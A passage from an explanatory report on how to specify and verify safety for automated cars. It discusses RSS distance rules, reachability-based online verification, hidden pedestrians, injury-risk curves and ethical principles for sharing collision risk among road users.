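A third formula covers sideways distance. Suppose that the car and the cyclist may each drift towards the other, accelerating sideways at 0.2 m/s² for half a second, and then cancel that movement at 1 m/s². With a final margin of 10 cm, the safe gap is 16 cm, so a car that leaves 30 cm when overtaking her satisfies the rule. If each may accelerate sideways at 1 m/s² instead, the safe gap is 60 cm and the same car breaks the rule. These figures are invented, and someone has to choose real ones before a car can apply the rule.

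### A guarantee about blame

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every road user followed these rules, there would be no collisions, an outcome they call "utopia". On a real street some people break the rules, and under RSS, whoever failed to make the proper response is responsible for a resulting crash. A car that always responds properly will never be responsible, provided that its assumptions hold, but it may still be involved in a crash that injures people.

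The rules do require a car to make up for other people's mistakes when it can avoid a crash without causing another. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in the car's path. The car must swerve into the next lane if that would not cause a different collision, even if doing so breaks a rule about lane markings. By the same principle, a car waiting at a red light should move out of the way of one about to hit it from behind, if it safely can.

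This duty does not help the child behind the van if the car detects her too late. RSS requires the car to allow for people its sensors cannot detect, but lets it assume that they will behave reasonably. It may, for instance, assume that a hidden person will emerge no faster than a certain speed, which can vary with the place and with who has priority.

To see how much this matters, take the response time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s² used earlier for this street. The child comes into view at the edge of the van, g metres to the side of the car's path, moving towards it at u metres per second. She reaches the path after g/u seconds. A car travelling at v metres per second that is just too close to stop needs 0.5 + v/12 seconds to reach the point where she will cross. It can always either stop short of that point or get its front past it before she arrives if

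v ≤ 12·(g/u − 0.5).

Suppose there is 1.5 m between the van and the car's path. If the child is assumed to move no faster than 1.5 m/s, a normal walking pace, the car may travel at 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h. If she may move at up to 2 m/s, the car must slow to about 11 km/h. If she may move at up to 3 m/s, an easy run for many children, the car's permitted speed is zero. Even these limits don't account for the chance that she runs into the side of the car.

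Suppose a regulator sets the assumed top speed of hidden pedestrians at walking pace, and a car doing 22 km/h kills a child who ran out. The car met its specification, and under RSS it was not responsible. That may be fair, since the same rule allows other people to use the street. But the verdict is only about blame, and it depends on the regulator's choice about how much care hidden children are owed.

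Some crashes may leave nobody responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car following another on a highway at a safe distance. The car ahead swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment, and the follower cannot stop in time. The follower was entitled to assume that the car ahead would keep a safe distance from anything in front of it. The car ahead did not, but it hit nothing, so it is unclear whether it is to blame for a crash between two other vehicles. To avoid such a crash at 30 m/s, the follower would have to stay 45 m behind the car ahead, even if it reacted instantly and could brake at 10 m/s², and many drivers keep a much shorter distance.

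### Inevitable collision states and reachable sets

A no-collision condition has to keep the car out of crashes and also out of states where a crash has become unavoidable, which roboticists call inevitable collision states. When the child appears 8 m ahead of a car doing 30 km/h, the car can't stop in time, so it is in such a state unless it can steer around her. Pek and Althoff note in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* that finding these states in arbitrary traffic takes a lot of computation, and that most methods reduce this computation by considering only one prediction of what each road user will do.

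Their own method uses "invariably safe" states, from which the car can stay free of collisions indefinitely, for example by stopping in a suitable place. The exact set of these states is hard to compute when other road users are moving, so they use a smaller set that they can compute in time. This set may leave out some safe states but includes no unsafe ones.

To allow for other people's movements, they use reachable sets. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss (2007), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars using Verification Techniques*, were already proposing to verify a car's safety while it drives, and Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tried the idea in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, give exact definitions.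 An object's reachable set at time t contains every state it could be in by then, given the measurement errors and the limits on its movement. Its occupancy set O(t) is the area that its body could cover in those states. The car's planned trajectory is collision-free up to time T if

O_car(t) ∩ O_other(t) = ∅ for every t from 0 to T,

meaning that the two areas never overlap, and if this holds for every other road user. The car has an occupancy set of its own because it never follows its plan exactly.

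Occupancy sets grow quickly. Pek and colleagues allow other vehicles up to 8 m/s² of acceleration or braking in their examples. A car travelling at 20 m/s could then be anywhere along an 8 m stretch after one second, a 32 m stretch after two and a 71 m stretch after three, if nothing else limited it. A few such sets would soon cover the whole road. Pek and colleagues shrink the sets by assuming that other vehicles do not reverse in a lane, accelerate beyond a set speed or move into a lane for oncoming traffic. If a vehicle breaks one of these rules, the software drops that assumption for that vehicle.

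The third rule is a problem on the street with the van, because the automated car has to use the oncoming lane to get past. If the approaching car ran the same software, it would rule out this manoeuvre until the automated car had entered its lane.

The second way to keep the sets small is to look only a few seconds ahead. The car's ordinary planner proposes a comfortable trajectory based on what other road users will probably do. The verification software finds the last point on that trajectory from which the car can still escape, and adds an emergency trajectory there, such as braking to a halt or swerving onto the hard shoulder. It then checks the combined trajectory against everything that other road users could legally do. If the check fails, the car carries out the emergency trajectory from the previous cycle, which the software has already verified. The ordinary planner can be of any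 kind, including a neural network that nobody can verify.

Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting property "legal safety". A legally safe car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. As with RSS, the guarantee covers only crashes that the car itself would cause.

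### What the tests showed

Pek and Althoff ran 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, they replaced its planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle, and the verified emergency trajectory stopped it just short of the dummy. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder.

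In a third test, Pek and Althoff placed a foam pedestrian at the edge of the lane and simulated its movement. The simulated pedestrian entered the lane at 1.5 m/s, at the last moment when the BMW could still avoid it. The car swerved around it into the next lane at about 12 m/s (44 km/h) and then stopped. This is good evidence that a real car can carry out the planned manoeuvre, but little evidence of how often real pedestrians leave enough time for one.

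They also tested whether the method would constantly interrupt normal driving. They recorded four trips by a human driver along a 17 km route near Munich and ran the software on the data afterwards. On the trip with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed. They judged about half of these failures justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. The unjustified failures mainly involved right-of-way rules that the software did not yet include, while others came from numerical errors in its solver. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 s and slowed the car by 30%.

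These figures are encouraging, but the driver had priority on most of the route, which makes it an easy test for a cautious car. The recorded traffic also could not react to the interventions. *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, an account by TUM, where the researchers developed the method, reports that later simulations showed no loss of driving performance.

### Which behaviour is foreseeable?

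Pek and Althoff object that RSS cannot give strong guarantees because it assumes that other road users follow common-sense rules, which they may not. But their own guarantee assumes that others act legally, at least until someone is seen breaking a rule. The introduction to RSS states that nobody can guarantee future safety without some assumption about other road users. The disagreement is therefore about which assumptions to make.

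Lawyers and engineers often say that a car must cope with "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour. That phrase has no formal definition, so each model replaces it with a list of limits, and the lists differ. In one example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a standing pedestrian accelerate at 2 m/s². Pek and Althoff cap acceleration at 0.6 m/s² and speed at 2 m/s. In the first second, a standing pedestrian can therefore move 1 m under the first set of limits but only 0.3 m under the second. Any parent would foresee a child sprinting out from behind a van, yet she would exceed both of Pek and Althoff's limits.

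Engineers could raise the limits to cover a child who runs faster than assumed. Measurements of how fast children run would help, but a child could always exceed the chosen limit, and raising it makes the car slower for everyone. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard they might brake, but leaves the values open. It therefore helps engineers notice a missing assumption, but not decide how fast to assume a child can run.

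### Worst cases that stop the traffic

A car that allows for everything that might happen may find no safe way to move. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) says that an automated car must accept some residual risk of collision or face the "freezing robot problem". Koopman and colleagues expect "gridlock 24 hours a day" if automated cars must treat every parked car as hiding a child.

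A frozen car can cause harm, as the robotaxis that blocked emergency vehicles showed. Driving very cautiously can also cause problems. In the first row of the table above, the car leaves a gap of 56.5 m at 72 km/h. Other drivers will move into that gap, and each time the automated car must drop back to restore it, which may surprise the driver behind.

Defenders of worst-case methods can reply that their formulas already limit the worst case. RSS excludes braking harder than b_max, and reachable sets exclude illegal moves until they occur. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous scenarios for testing, still describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative. It calls this desirable for a guarantee but unhelpful for finding the point at which a crash becomes physically unavoidable. How conservative the distances are depends on the parameters, and the physical parameters vary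 too much for a single set of values to cover.

Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe gap for different combinations of brakes and road surface, with both cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and a response time of 0.5 s. The gap ranges from 1.4 m, when the rear car brakes extremely well and the front car poorly, to 727 m, when the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip. Both extremes can occur on the same road. In snow, the front car may brake on cleared tyre tracks while the rear car has its wheels slightly to the side, on ice. Slopes, bends, worn tyres and overheated brakes also change the stopping distance, and a car that hits a fallen boulder stops much faster than any brakes could stop it.

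A car that kept 727 m from everyone would be useless on a dry summer day. Koopman and colleagues therefore divide the operational design domain into many small parts, called micro-ODDs, each with narrow limits on conditions such as friction and slope. One might cover dry, level highways and another icy hills. Engineers can prove a safe distance for each, and the car estimates which micro-ODD it is in and applies the corresponding distance. The same approach could help on the street with the van. The car might slow a little because children live nearby, and slow to a crawl if a ball rolls into the road, since a child may be chasing it.

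The proofs within each micro-ODD remain exact, but the car may be wrong about which micro-ODD it is in. If it selects "dry" just before an unseen patch of ice, its proof is valid but doesn't apply to the road ahead. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not remove this uncertainty. They argue that it separates what engineers can prove from what the car must estimate, and they leave the mathematics of switching between micro-ODDs for future work. This separation seems a real improvement over hiding a guess inside a supposed worst case, although the overall guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate.

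More recent work adapts the formula itself. *VLM-CASE* (2026) uses a vision-language model, a neural network that processes both images and text, to adjust the safe distance to the conditions. It limits the car's assumed braking to μg, where μ is the friction coefficient of the road surface and g is gravity. In the example at 20 m/s, a slippery road with μ = 0.3 would increase the safe gap from 56.5 m to about 78 m. It also adds a margin for poor visibility,

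Δ = (d₀ + τ·v)·(1 − o)^α,

where o is the quality of the forward view, from 0 to 1, v is the car's speed, and d₀, τ and α are constants that the designers choose. With a perfect view the margin is zero and the ordinary RSS distance returns. This makes the car more cautious in fog without making it slow in sunshine, but the distance now depends on whether the system has judged the road and the view correctly.

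*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. Connection delay adds to the response time. With assumed braking of 4 m/s², each extra tenth of a second adds 3.3 m to the safe gap at 20 m/s, so the proof also depends on an assumption about the quality of the mobile network.

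### Objects that the proof takes as given

All these methods apply only to objects that the car has already detected. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first develop their driving policy for a car with perfect knowledge of its surroundings and deal with sensing errors separately. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. If the car misses a pedestrian, the software computes no occupancy set for her. The planned trajectory can then pass the check and still hit her, even though the proof is correct for the objects the car has detected.

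To include perception in the specification, someone would have to define "pedestrian" in terms of what the sensors record. For a camera, that means a formula that is true of exactly the pixel arrays that show a pedestrian, and nobody has written one. People crouch, carry boxes, push prams and wear costumes, and a poster of a person can look more like a pedestrian than a real pedestrian half hidden by a van. Engineers instead train a classifier on labelled examples, which usually recognises pedestrians, but they have no independent definition against which to prove it correct.

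The limits on an object's movement depend on its classification. Pek and colleagues use a database with a separate mathematical model for each type of road user, such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians. In Burton and colleagues' example, the label changes from pedestrian to road sign between two frames. A verifier that used the second label would treat the pedestrian as stationary and leave out most of the positions she could reach, since at a walking speed of 2 m/s she can be 4 m away in two seconds.

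Treating every object as if it might move like the fastest kind of road user would avoid the problem, but the car would freeze again because it would have to allow for every litter bin on the pavement moving into the road. Redundancy is a better solution, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect any object. If each missed a dangerous object in one hour out of 100,000, and their errors were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. They claim their approach can meet a target of one death per billion hours of driving with only about 100,000 hours of recorded data.

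Independence, however, is hard to establish. A camera and a radar have different weaknesses, but two classifiers trained on upright pedestrians may both miss someone lying in the road. Koopman and colleagues add that even ordinary sensor noise leaves some chance, however small, that a run of bad readings will cause a crash. A specification that includes perception therefore has to state how often it is allowed to be wrong and how the car should drive when the car's perception is uncertain.

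## Measuring the risk of a manoeuvre

A car that has to rule out every possible collision may never get past the van. A less strict specification lets the car take some risk and puts a ceiling on the amount. For a person i and a planned trajectory, the risk is

R_i = Σ P(e) · S_i(e),

where the sum runs over the events e that could happen if the car follows that trajectory, P(e) is the probability of each event and S_i(e) is its severity for that person. The specification then requires R_i to stay below a limit. Somebody still has to decide how low the limit should be and whether one person's risk weighs more than another's, but the car can't apply either decision until it can calculate R_i.

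Goodall reproduces a worked example from a Google patent. An automated car is waiting behind a large truck that hides the traffic light, and it could move into the left lane for a better view. The patent multiplies the magnitude of each bad event by its probability. Being hit from behind in the new lane scores 10,000 × 0.03% = 3, and hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road scores 100,000 × 0.001% = 1. Two other kinds of crash bring the total to 6.5, and the loss of some sensor information adds 1.5. If the car is due to turn right at the light, being in the left lane adds another 50, which is more than all the crashes combined. The magnitudes are only illustrative, but anyone judging a car by such a sum should check them first, because the calculation works the same way whether or not they are reasonable.

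### Predicting where people will be

In practice, the car uses a prediction model to estimate where each road user will be at each moment of the next few seconds, rather than listing events one by one. Geisslinger and colleagues use a neural network that gives a most likely position and a two-dimensional normal distribution around it. The probability of a collision at a given moment is the share of the distribution covering positions where the road user and the car would overlap.

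These momentary probabilities are hard to combine. If the car spends twenty time steps near the cyclist, each with a 1% chance of a collision, the overall chance of a collision could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, depending on how the outcomes at different steps are related. Geisslinger and colleagues multiply probability by harm at each step and take the highest value as the risk of the whole trajectory. This avoids counting the same danger twenty times, but it can understate the risk of staying close to someone for a long time.

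*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses a faster method. Its software first checks whether the car and the other road user would overlap if both followed their expected paths. If they would not, it sets the collision probability to zero. Otherwise, it measures the distance D between their expected positions, in standard deviations of the prediction, and sets the probability to e^(−D²/2).

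This saves a lot of computation but estimates probability poorly. A child who will most likely stay on the pavement adds nothing to the score, even if there is a real chance that she will run out. And when the two expected positions coincide, the formula gives a probability of 1 however uncertain the prediction is. Such a score can help a planner to compare trajectories, but checking a limit of one in a million requires an actual probability.

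### Injury curves

How badly a crash hurts someone depends largely on how abruptly it changes their speed. For party A in a collision with party B, Geisslinger and colleagues calculate this change as

Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α),

where m and v are the masses and speeds of the two parties and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which they meet. Two cars travelling at 50 and 30 km/h meet at 20 km/h if they are going the same way, and at 80 km/h if they crash head-on. The fraction in front gives the lighter party most of the change. When a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 48 km/h, her speed changes by about 46 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h.

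An S-shaped curve then converts the change in speed into harm between 0 and 1:

H = 1/(1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area)).

The constant c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash records, with one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. H is the probability of an injury that trauma researchers grade as serious or worse. It does not include property damage, and Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left out age and sex. They also counted a death the same as a serious injury, because they did not want to decide in general whether death is worse than a life-long disability.

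For pedestrians, the car's mass matters little. Doubling it to 3,000 kg raises the pedestrian's share of the change in speed only from 95% to 98%. The height of the car's front matters much more. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. At 56 km/h, the probability of a serious injury was about 52% for a car of median height and 91% for a median pickup truck. A harm model that includes mass but not front height would predict almost the same harm from both vehicles.

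### Passing the van at three speeds

Monfort and Mueller publish their formulas, so anyone can apply them to the street with the van. For a person of average age and a vehicle of average front height in their sample, the probability of a serious or fatal injury at an impact speed of v km/h is about

1/(1 + e^(4.35 − 0.091·v)).

The table combines this with the 0.5 s reaction time and 6 m/s² braking used earlier. Each percentage is the probability that the pedestrian is seriously injured or killed.

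| Speed of the car | Pedestrian steps out 8 m ahead | Pedestrian steps out 4 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | hit at 48 km/h, 51% | hit at 50 km/h, 55% |
| 30 km/h | hit at 17 km/h, 6% | hit at 30 km/h, 16% |
| 20 km/h | car stops | hit at 14 km/h, 5% |

Suppose that a pedestrian steps out 8 m ahead of the car on one pass in 100,000. Per million passes, the car then seriously injures about 5.1 people at 50 km/h, 0.6 at 30 km/h and none at 20 km/h. If someone also steps out 4 m ahead on one pass in 100,000, the figures rise to 10.6, 2.2 and 0.5. The first estimate for 20 km/h was zero only because it left out the 4 m case.

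The measured benefit of slowing down also depends on which injury is counted. When the pedestrian steps out 8 m ahead, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h makes a serious injury about nine times less likely and a death about forty times less likely. Monfort and Mueller's curve for fatal injuries gives a risk of 7% at an impact speed of 48 km/h and 0.2% at 17 km/h. A harm score that treats both outcomes alike therefore undervalues slowing down.

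The curves are uncertain. Monfort and Mueller put a 10% risk of death at 50 km/h, but an earlier American study they cite put it at 39 km/h. Estimates for serious injury are closer. Monfort and Mueller put a 10% risk at 24 km/h, and Autoliv, a maker of airbags and seat belts, puts it at 25 km/h. But Monfort and Mueller left out everyone under 16, because a child's height changes where the car strikes her, so their curve doesn't cover the child behind the van. The risk also rises with age. At 17 km/h an 80-year-old has about a 16% chance of serious injury, compared with 6% for the average adult in the sample. Leaving age out, as Geisslinger and colleagues do, prevents a car from using age to decide whom to put at risk, but it also makes the car underestimate the danger to old people.

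### Three kinds of limit

The simplest limit is a chance constraint, which requires the probability of a collision not to exceed some small number ε. It treats a bump at walking pace and a fatal crash as equally bad. A limit on expected harm accounts for severity by using the full sum R_i. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) applies to the average harm across the worst outcomes, which make up a chosen fraction of all possible outcomes.

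These limits can allow different trajectories. The collision rates below are invented, and the table covers only the pedestrian behind the van. The harm per collision is based on the impact speeds of 17 and 48 km/h above.

| Pass | Collisions per million passes | Harm per collision | Expected serious injuries per million passes | Average harm in the worst one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h, close to the van | 50 | 0.06 | 3.0 | 0.06 |
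| 50 km/h, further out | 10 | 0.51 | 5.1 | 0.51 |
| 50 km/h, mostly in the oncoming lane | 2 | 0.51 | 1.0 | 0.51 |

A limit of 20 collisions per million allows both fast passes but not the slow one. A limit of four serious injuries per million allows the slow pass and the one in the oncoming lane. If the average harm in the worst one-in-a-million cases must stay below 0.1, only the slow pass is allowed, although it seriously injures three times as many people as the pass in the oncoming lane. A regulator could defend that choice by arguing that severe crashes deserve extra weight, but would have to justify the additional injuries.

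CVaR also depends on the size of the tail. If we average over the worst one in 10,000 passes instead, the three figures become 0.030, 0.051 and 0.010, each of which is the expected harm multiplied by 10,000. This happens whenever collisions are rarer than the chosen fraction, because the rest of the tail consists of passes without a collision. Since planners often use the worst 5% or so of outcomes, a CVaR limit on injuries would add nothing to a limit on expected harm.

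Planners avoid this problem by applying CVaR to the clearance between the car and other road users, which varies even when nobody is hit. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) applies it to the amount by which the car falls short of a safe distance. Keeping the worst shortfalls small reduces both their frequency and their size, so the method is stricter than a chance constraint at the same level, and it is also easier for an optimiser to handle. However, a planner that measures only distance treats passing half a metre from a parked van the same as passing half a metre from a cyclist, although the risks are very different.

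*Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* and *RiSE-Drive* (2026) estimate the tail from a limited number of possible futures. *RiSE-Drive* ranks trajectories by their average outcome, their worst outcomes and how much the outcomes vary between futures. This ranking can only account for dangers that appear in the sample. If a child runs into the road on one pass in 10,000, a planner that draws 100 futures at random has about a 1% chance of including her. If she isn't included, the average of the worst outcomes won't reflect the risk of hitting her.

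Sometimes no trajectory meets the risk limit. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that requiring zero risk at every step may leave the car with no allowed action, so it lets the planner exceed the limit with a penalty, up to a cap. Geisslinger and colleagues use a maximum acceptable risk, but do not propose a value for it. The car may exceed this maximum only if it has no other option. In their example, overtaking some cyclists would exceed it, so the car stays behind them.

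### Results from risk-aware planners

Li and Okhrin trained a driving agent on 1,300 recorded traffic scenarios and penalised it for risk to itself and to others. On 75 new scenarios, its average risk score for other road users was 0.071, compared with 0.398 for an agent trained without the penalty. The score for the car itself was also lower, at 0.029 compared with 0.082. In one scenario, which resembles the street with the van, there was a cyclist ahead on a two-way road and heavy oncoming traffic. The agent trained without the penalty tried to overtake with very little room, while the risk-aware agent stayed behind.

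That is a sensible change in behaviour, but Li and Okhrin graded the agent with much the same measure that they had trained it to reduce. The figure of 0.071 also cannot be a literal chance of serious injury, since no one would allow a car on the road if it seriously injured somebody in one scenario out of fourteen. The scores can show that one agent drives more cautiously than another, but not that either meets a limit stated in injuries per mile.

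*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* tested a planner in 683 simulated scenarios. When the planner accounted for the danger the car posed to others as well as to itself, other road users' risk fell by 8.4% to 22.3%, while the car's own risk rose by 7.5% to 8.7%. The planner also estimated how well other road users could predict the car's movements. The car merged into a narrow gap when they could predict its movements well, but otherwise slowed and took a larger gap, which seems right for a car in someone's blind spot. However, the researchers set the others' uncertainty by hand, and the simulated road users did not react to the car.

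### How small risks add up

Suppose a specification allows a one-in-a-million chance of a collision per manoeuvre, and the car makes ten manoeuvres per mile. If every manoeuvre carries the full allowed risk, the car will average ten collisions per million miles. Expected collisions add up like this even if the manoeuvres are not independent.

Li and Okhrin cite official figures showing that American traffic killed 7,522 pedestrians and injured more than 67,000 in 2022. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so human drivers kill or injure about one pedestrian per 40 million miles. If the automated car's collisions were all with pedestrians, it would hit them about 400 times as often. The comparison is rough, because the national mileage includes motorways where hardly anyone walks, and the casualty figures leave out people who were hit but not injured. Even so, "one in a million"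 is far less strict than it sounds. To match human drivers, the automated car would have to average about one collision per 400 million manoeuvres.

Most manoeuvres would use only a fraction of their allowance, so the expected rate would be below the maximum of ten collisions per million miles. But the specification has to define a manoeuvre. If the planner checks its limit ten times a second, passing the van in five seconds involves fifty checks, and applying the limit to each check could allow up to fifty times as much risk as applying it to the whole pass.

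An alternative is to give the car a risk budget for a longer period. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* derives the cap for each step from a safety condition on a whole window of steps. A budget for a whole trip would let the car drive very cautiously on most streets and take a little more risk where caution would leave it stuck. It would also let the car expose the cyclist beside the van to more danger because the previous mile had been quiet, even though she gained nothing from that quiet mile.

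### People the car cannot see

No prediction model can estimate the movements of someone the car has not detected. One approach is to compute a reachable set, which contains every position that anyone who might be in the hidden area could reach. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, update this set as the car moves. Their planner also accounts for what the car may see later, including an empty pavement.

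On the street with the van, this could avoid a lot of unnecessary braking. At 30 km/h the car needs about 10 m to stop. It can therefore keep its speed until it is 10 m from where a child might step out, as long as it plans to brake at that point if it still can't see behind the van. If it can see before then that nobody is there, it doesn't have to brake. A planner that ignored future views would slow down earlier. Nyberg and colleagues guarantee that the car avoids a collision with possible hidden road users, and they demonstrate the planner in one difficult simulated scenario.

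*Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) estimates the risk from hidden vehicles at junctions. In simulation, its planner completed its task up to 30.17% faster than the methods it was compared with, and the researchers also tried it on a real vehicle. But the planner assumes that hidden vehicles stay in their lanes, and the paper acknowledges that reliable estimates become difficult around pedestrians and dense obstacles. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well it would estimate the risk from a child hidden behind a van.

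To estimate the probability that a child will step out from behind a parked vehicle, engineers would have to count how often people do so. The resulting rate depends on which streets and hours they include. An average over a whole city and day would be far too low outside a school at half past three and too high at four in the morning. Someone has to choose which average to use, because the car's sensor data cannot determine which one applies.

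The car also cannot observe other drivers' intentions. The oncoming driver may be about to slow down and let the car pass the van, or may not have noticed the car. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) makes the required safety margin depend on β, the car's confidence in its reading of other drivers. It adds κ·(1/β − 1) to the ordinary margin, where κ is a constant. The addition is zero at full confidence (β = 1), κ at β = 0.5, and 3κ at β = 0.25. The car can edge out to see how the other driver responds, then go ahead once the response is clear. Edging out puts the other driver at a small risk, which the risk calculation should include.

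### Wrong predictions and missing events

A correct risk calculation can still give the wrong answer if the predictions it uses are badly calibrated. When a well-calibrated model gives many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Small errors matter most for rare events. Suppose the car predicts the cyclist's sideways position with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and leaves a gap of 2.4 m so that the chance of her reaching the car is one in a million. If the true standard deviation is 0.6 m, the chance is more than thirty times as high. This is one reason the risk set in the software is not the same as the risk on the road. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) similarly says that, in its own method, a tolerance of 5% does not mean that the system is under 5% risk.

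*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) corrects for such errors by comparing predicted clearances with those that actually occurred. The general technique, conformal prediction, finds a margin large enough to cover the overestimate in all but a small share of past cases, then subtracts that margin from new predictions. It doesn't require knowing the true distribution, but it assumes that future traffic resembles the recorded traffic. It also needs a lot of data, about a million comparable cases to support a guarantee of one failure in a million.

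Corrections of this kind don't help with an event that nobody included in the sum. A list of events could easily include hitting a pedestrian but omit dragging her afterwards, as the Cruise car did. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though every component works as designed, for instance because the designers did not foresee a situation. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Under the standard, developers should reduce the group of scenarios that are both hazardous and unknown.

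Since no term in the sum is negative, leaving out a harmful event can only make the total too low. Engineers could add a fixed allowance for unlisted events to every manoeuvre's total, but they would have to estimate it without having observed those events. The allowance may also stop the car from driving at all, and it can't help the car choose the safer way past the van because it is the same for every trajectory.

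## Dividing risk among the people on the road

When the automated car overtakes the cyclist beside the van, giving her more room brings it closer to the oncoming car. A limit on total risk does not determine where between them it should drive. Suppose engineers estimate the following invented numbers of serious injuries per million passes for two positions on the road.

| | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Passenger | Total |
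|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, closer to the cyclist | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Option B, further out | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Option A has the lower total risk, but the cyclist bears three quarters of it. A specification that minimises total risk requires A, while one that minimises either the highest individual risk or the differences in risk between people requires B. Over a million passes, B injures three fewer cyclists than A but two more oncoming drivers and two more passengers. Waiting behind the cyclist might be better than either option, but a car that does overtake has to choose some gap.

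Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a similar choice for a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Moving towards the cyclist raises her risk, while moving towards the much heavier truck raises the risk to the car's occupants.

### Why one principle is not enough

Each of these ways of sharing risk gives strange results when used alone. Geisslinger shows this with pairs of options for two people, again scoring harm from 0 to 1.

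- **Minimising the sum.** In one option, the first person has a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm and the second is safe. In the other, each has a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6. The totals are 0.5 and 0.6, so this principle puts the whole risk on one person.
- **Equalising risk.** Either both people are certain to suffer the greatest possible harm, or one has a 10% chance of a harm of 0.1 and the other is safe. Only the first option is perfectly equal, so this principle selects it, although it is far worse for both.
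- **Minimising the worst harm, whatever its probability.** Either the two people are certain to suffer harms of 0.6 and 0.5, or each has a 50% chance of a harm of 1. This principle selects the certain injuries.

The last example is the weakest, since many people would accept a certain injury to avoid an even chance of death. It becomes convincing if the chance of the greatest harm is one in a million, because the principle still selects the certain injuries.

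In its 2020 report *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a European Commission expert group recommended that developers use "shared ethical principles" in managing risk. Geisslinger reads this as a reason to combine several principles.

### A cost for each principle

At each time step, the planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built generates many possible trajectories and calculates the risk to every detected road user under each. It sorts the trajectories into four levels, from worst to best: physically impossible, certain to cause a collision if followed as planned, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid. The car takes a trajectory from the best level available. Among valid trajectories, it takes the one that scores best on risk, comfort and progress combined, and if none is valid, it considers only risk.

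Geisslinger and colleagues define the risk cost as

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R,

where the w's are weights. For n people with risks R_i and possible harms H_i, the four terms are

- J_B = (1/n)·Σ R_i, the average risk, which they call the Bayes principle;
- J_E, the average of |R_i − R_j| over all pairs of people, for equality;
- J_M = (max H_i)^γ, the worst possible harm raised to a power γ of at least 1, for the maximin principle;
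- J_R = Σ r_i·R_i, a discount for people who are responsible for the danger, where r_i is at least 0 and less than 1.

In the street example, J_B is 2.67 per million for option A and 3 for option B, while J_E is 3.33 for A and 0 for B. If the crashes would be equally severe and nobody is responsible for the danger, B has the lower cost whenever w_E is more than a tenth of w_B. The maximin term, J_M, is then the same for both options because it ignores probability. Halving the cyclist's chance of being hit would not change J_M, so this term does not protect the worst-off by lowering the highest individual risk.

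The fifth principle, maximum acceptable risk, limits the risk to any one person. A limit of 5 per million would exclude option A, whatever the weights. A limit of 2 per million would exclude both options, and the car would have to stay behind the cyclist.

The equality term can lead the planner to raise one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose the cyclist and the oncoming driver each face a risk of 3 per million whatever the car does, while the passenger's risk can be either 1 or 3 per million. With equal weights, the average and equality terms add up to 3.67 if the passenger's risk is 1 and to 3 if it is 3, so the planner would choose the higher risk for the passenger. Philosophers call this levelling down. In this formula it can happen whenever w_E is more than half of w_B.

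A road user can acquire responsibility in three ways. The first is breaking a rule, so a person who could reach a possible collision only by moving illegally is responsible for avoiding it. The second is bringing a dangerous vehicle into traffic, so every motor vehicle gets a small r_i that depends on its mass. The third is having more options, as when the driver behind can brake but the driver in front can do nothing.

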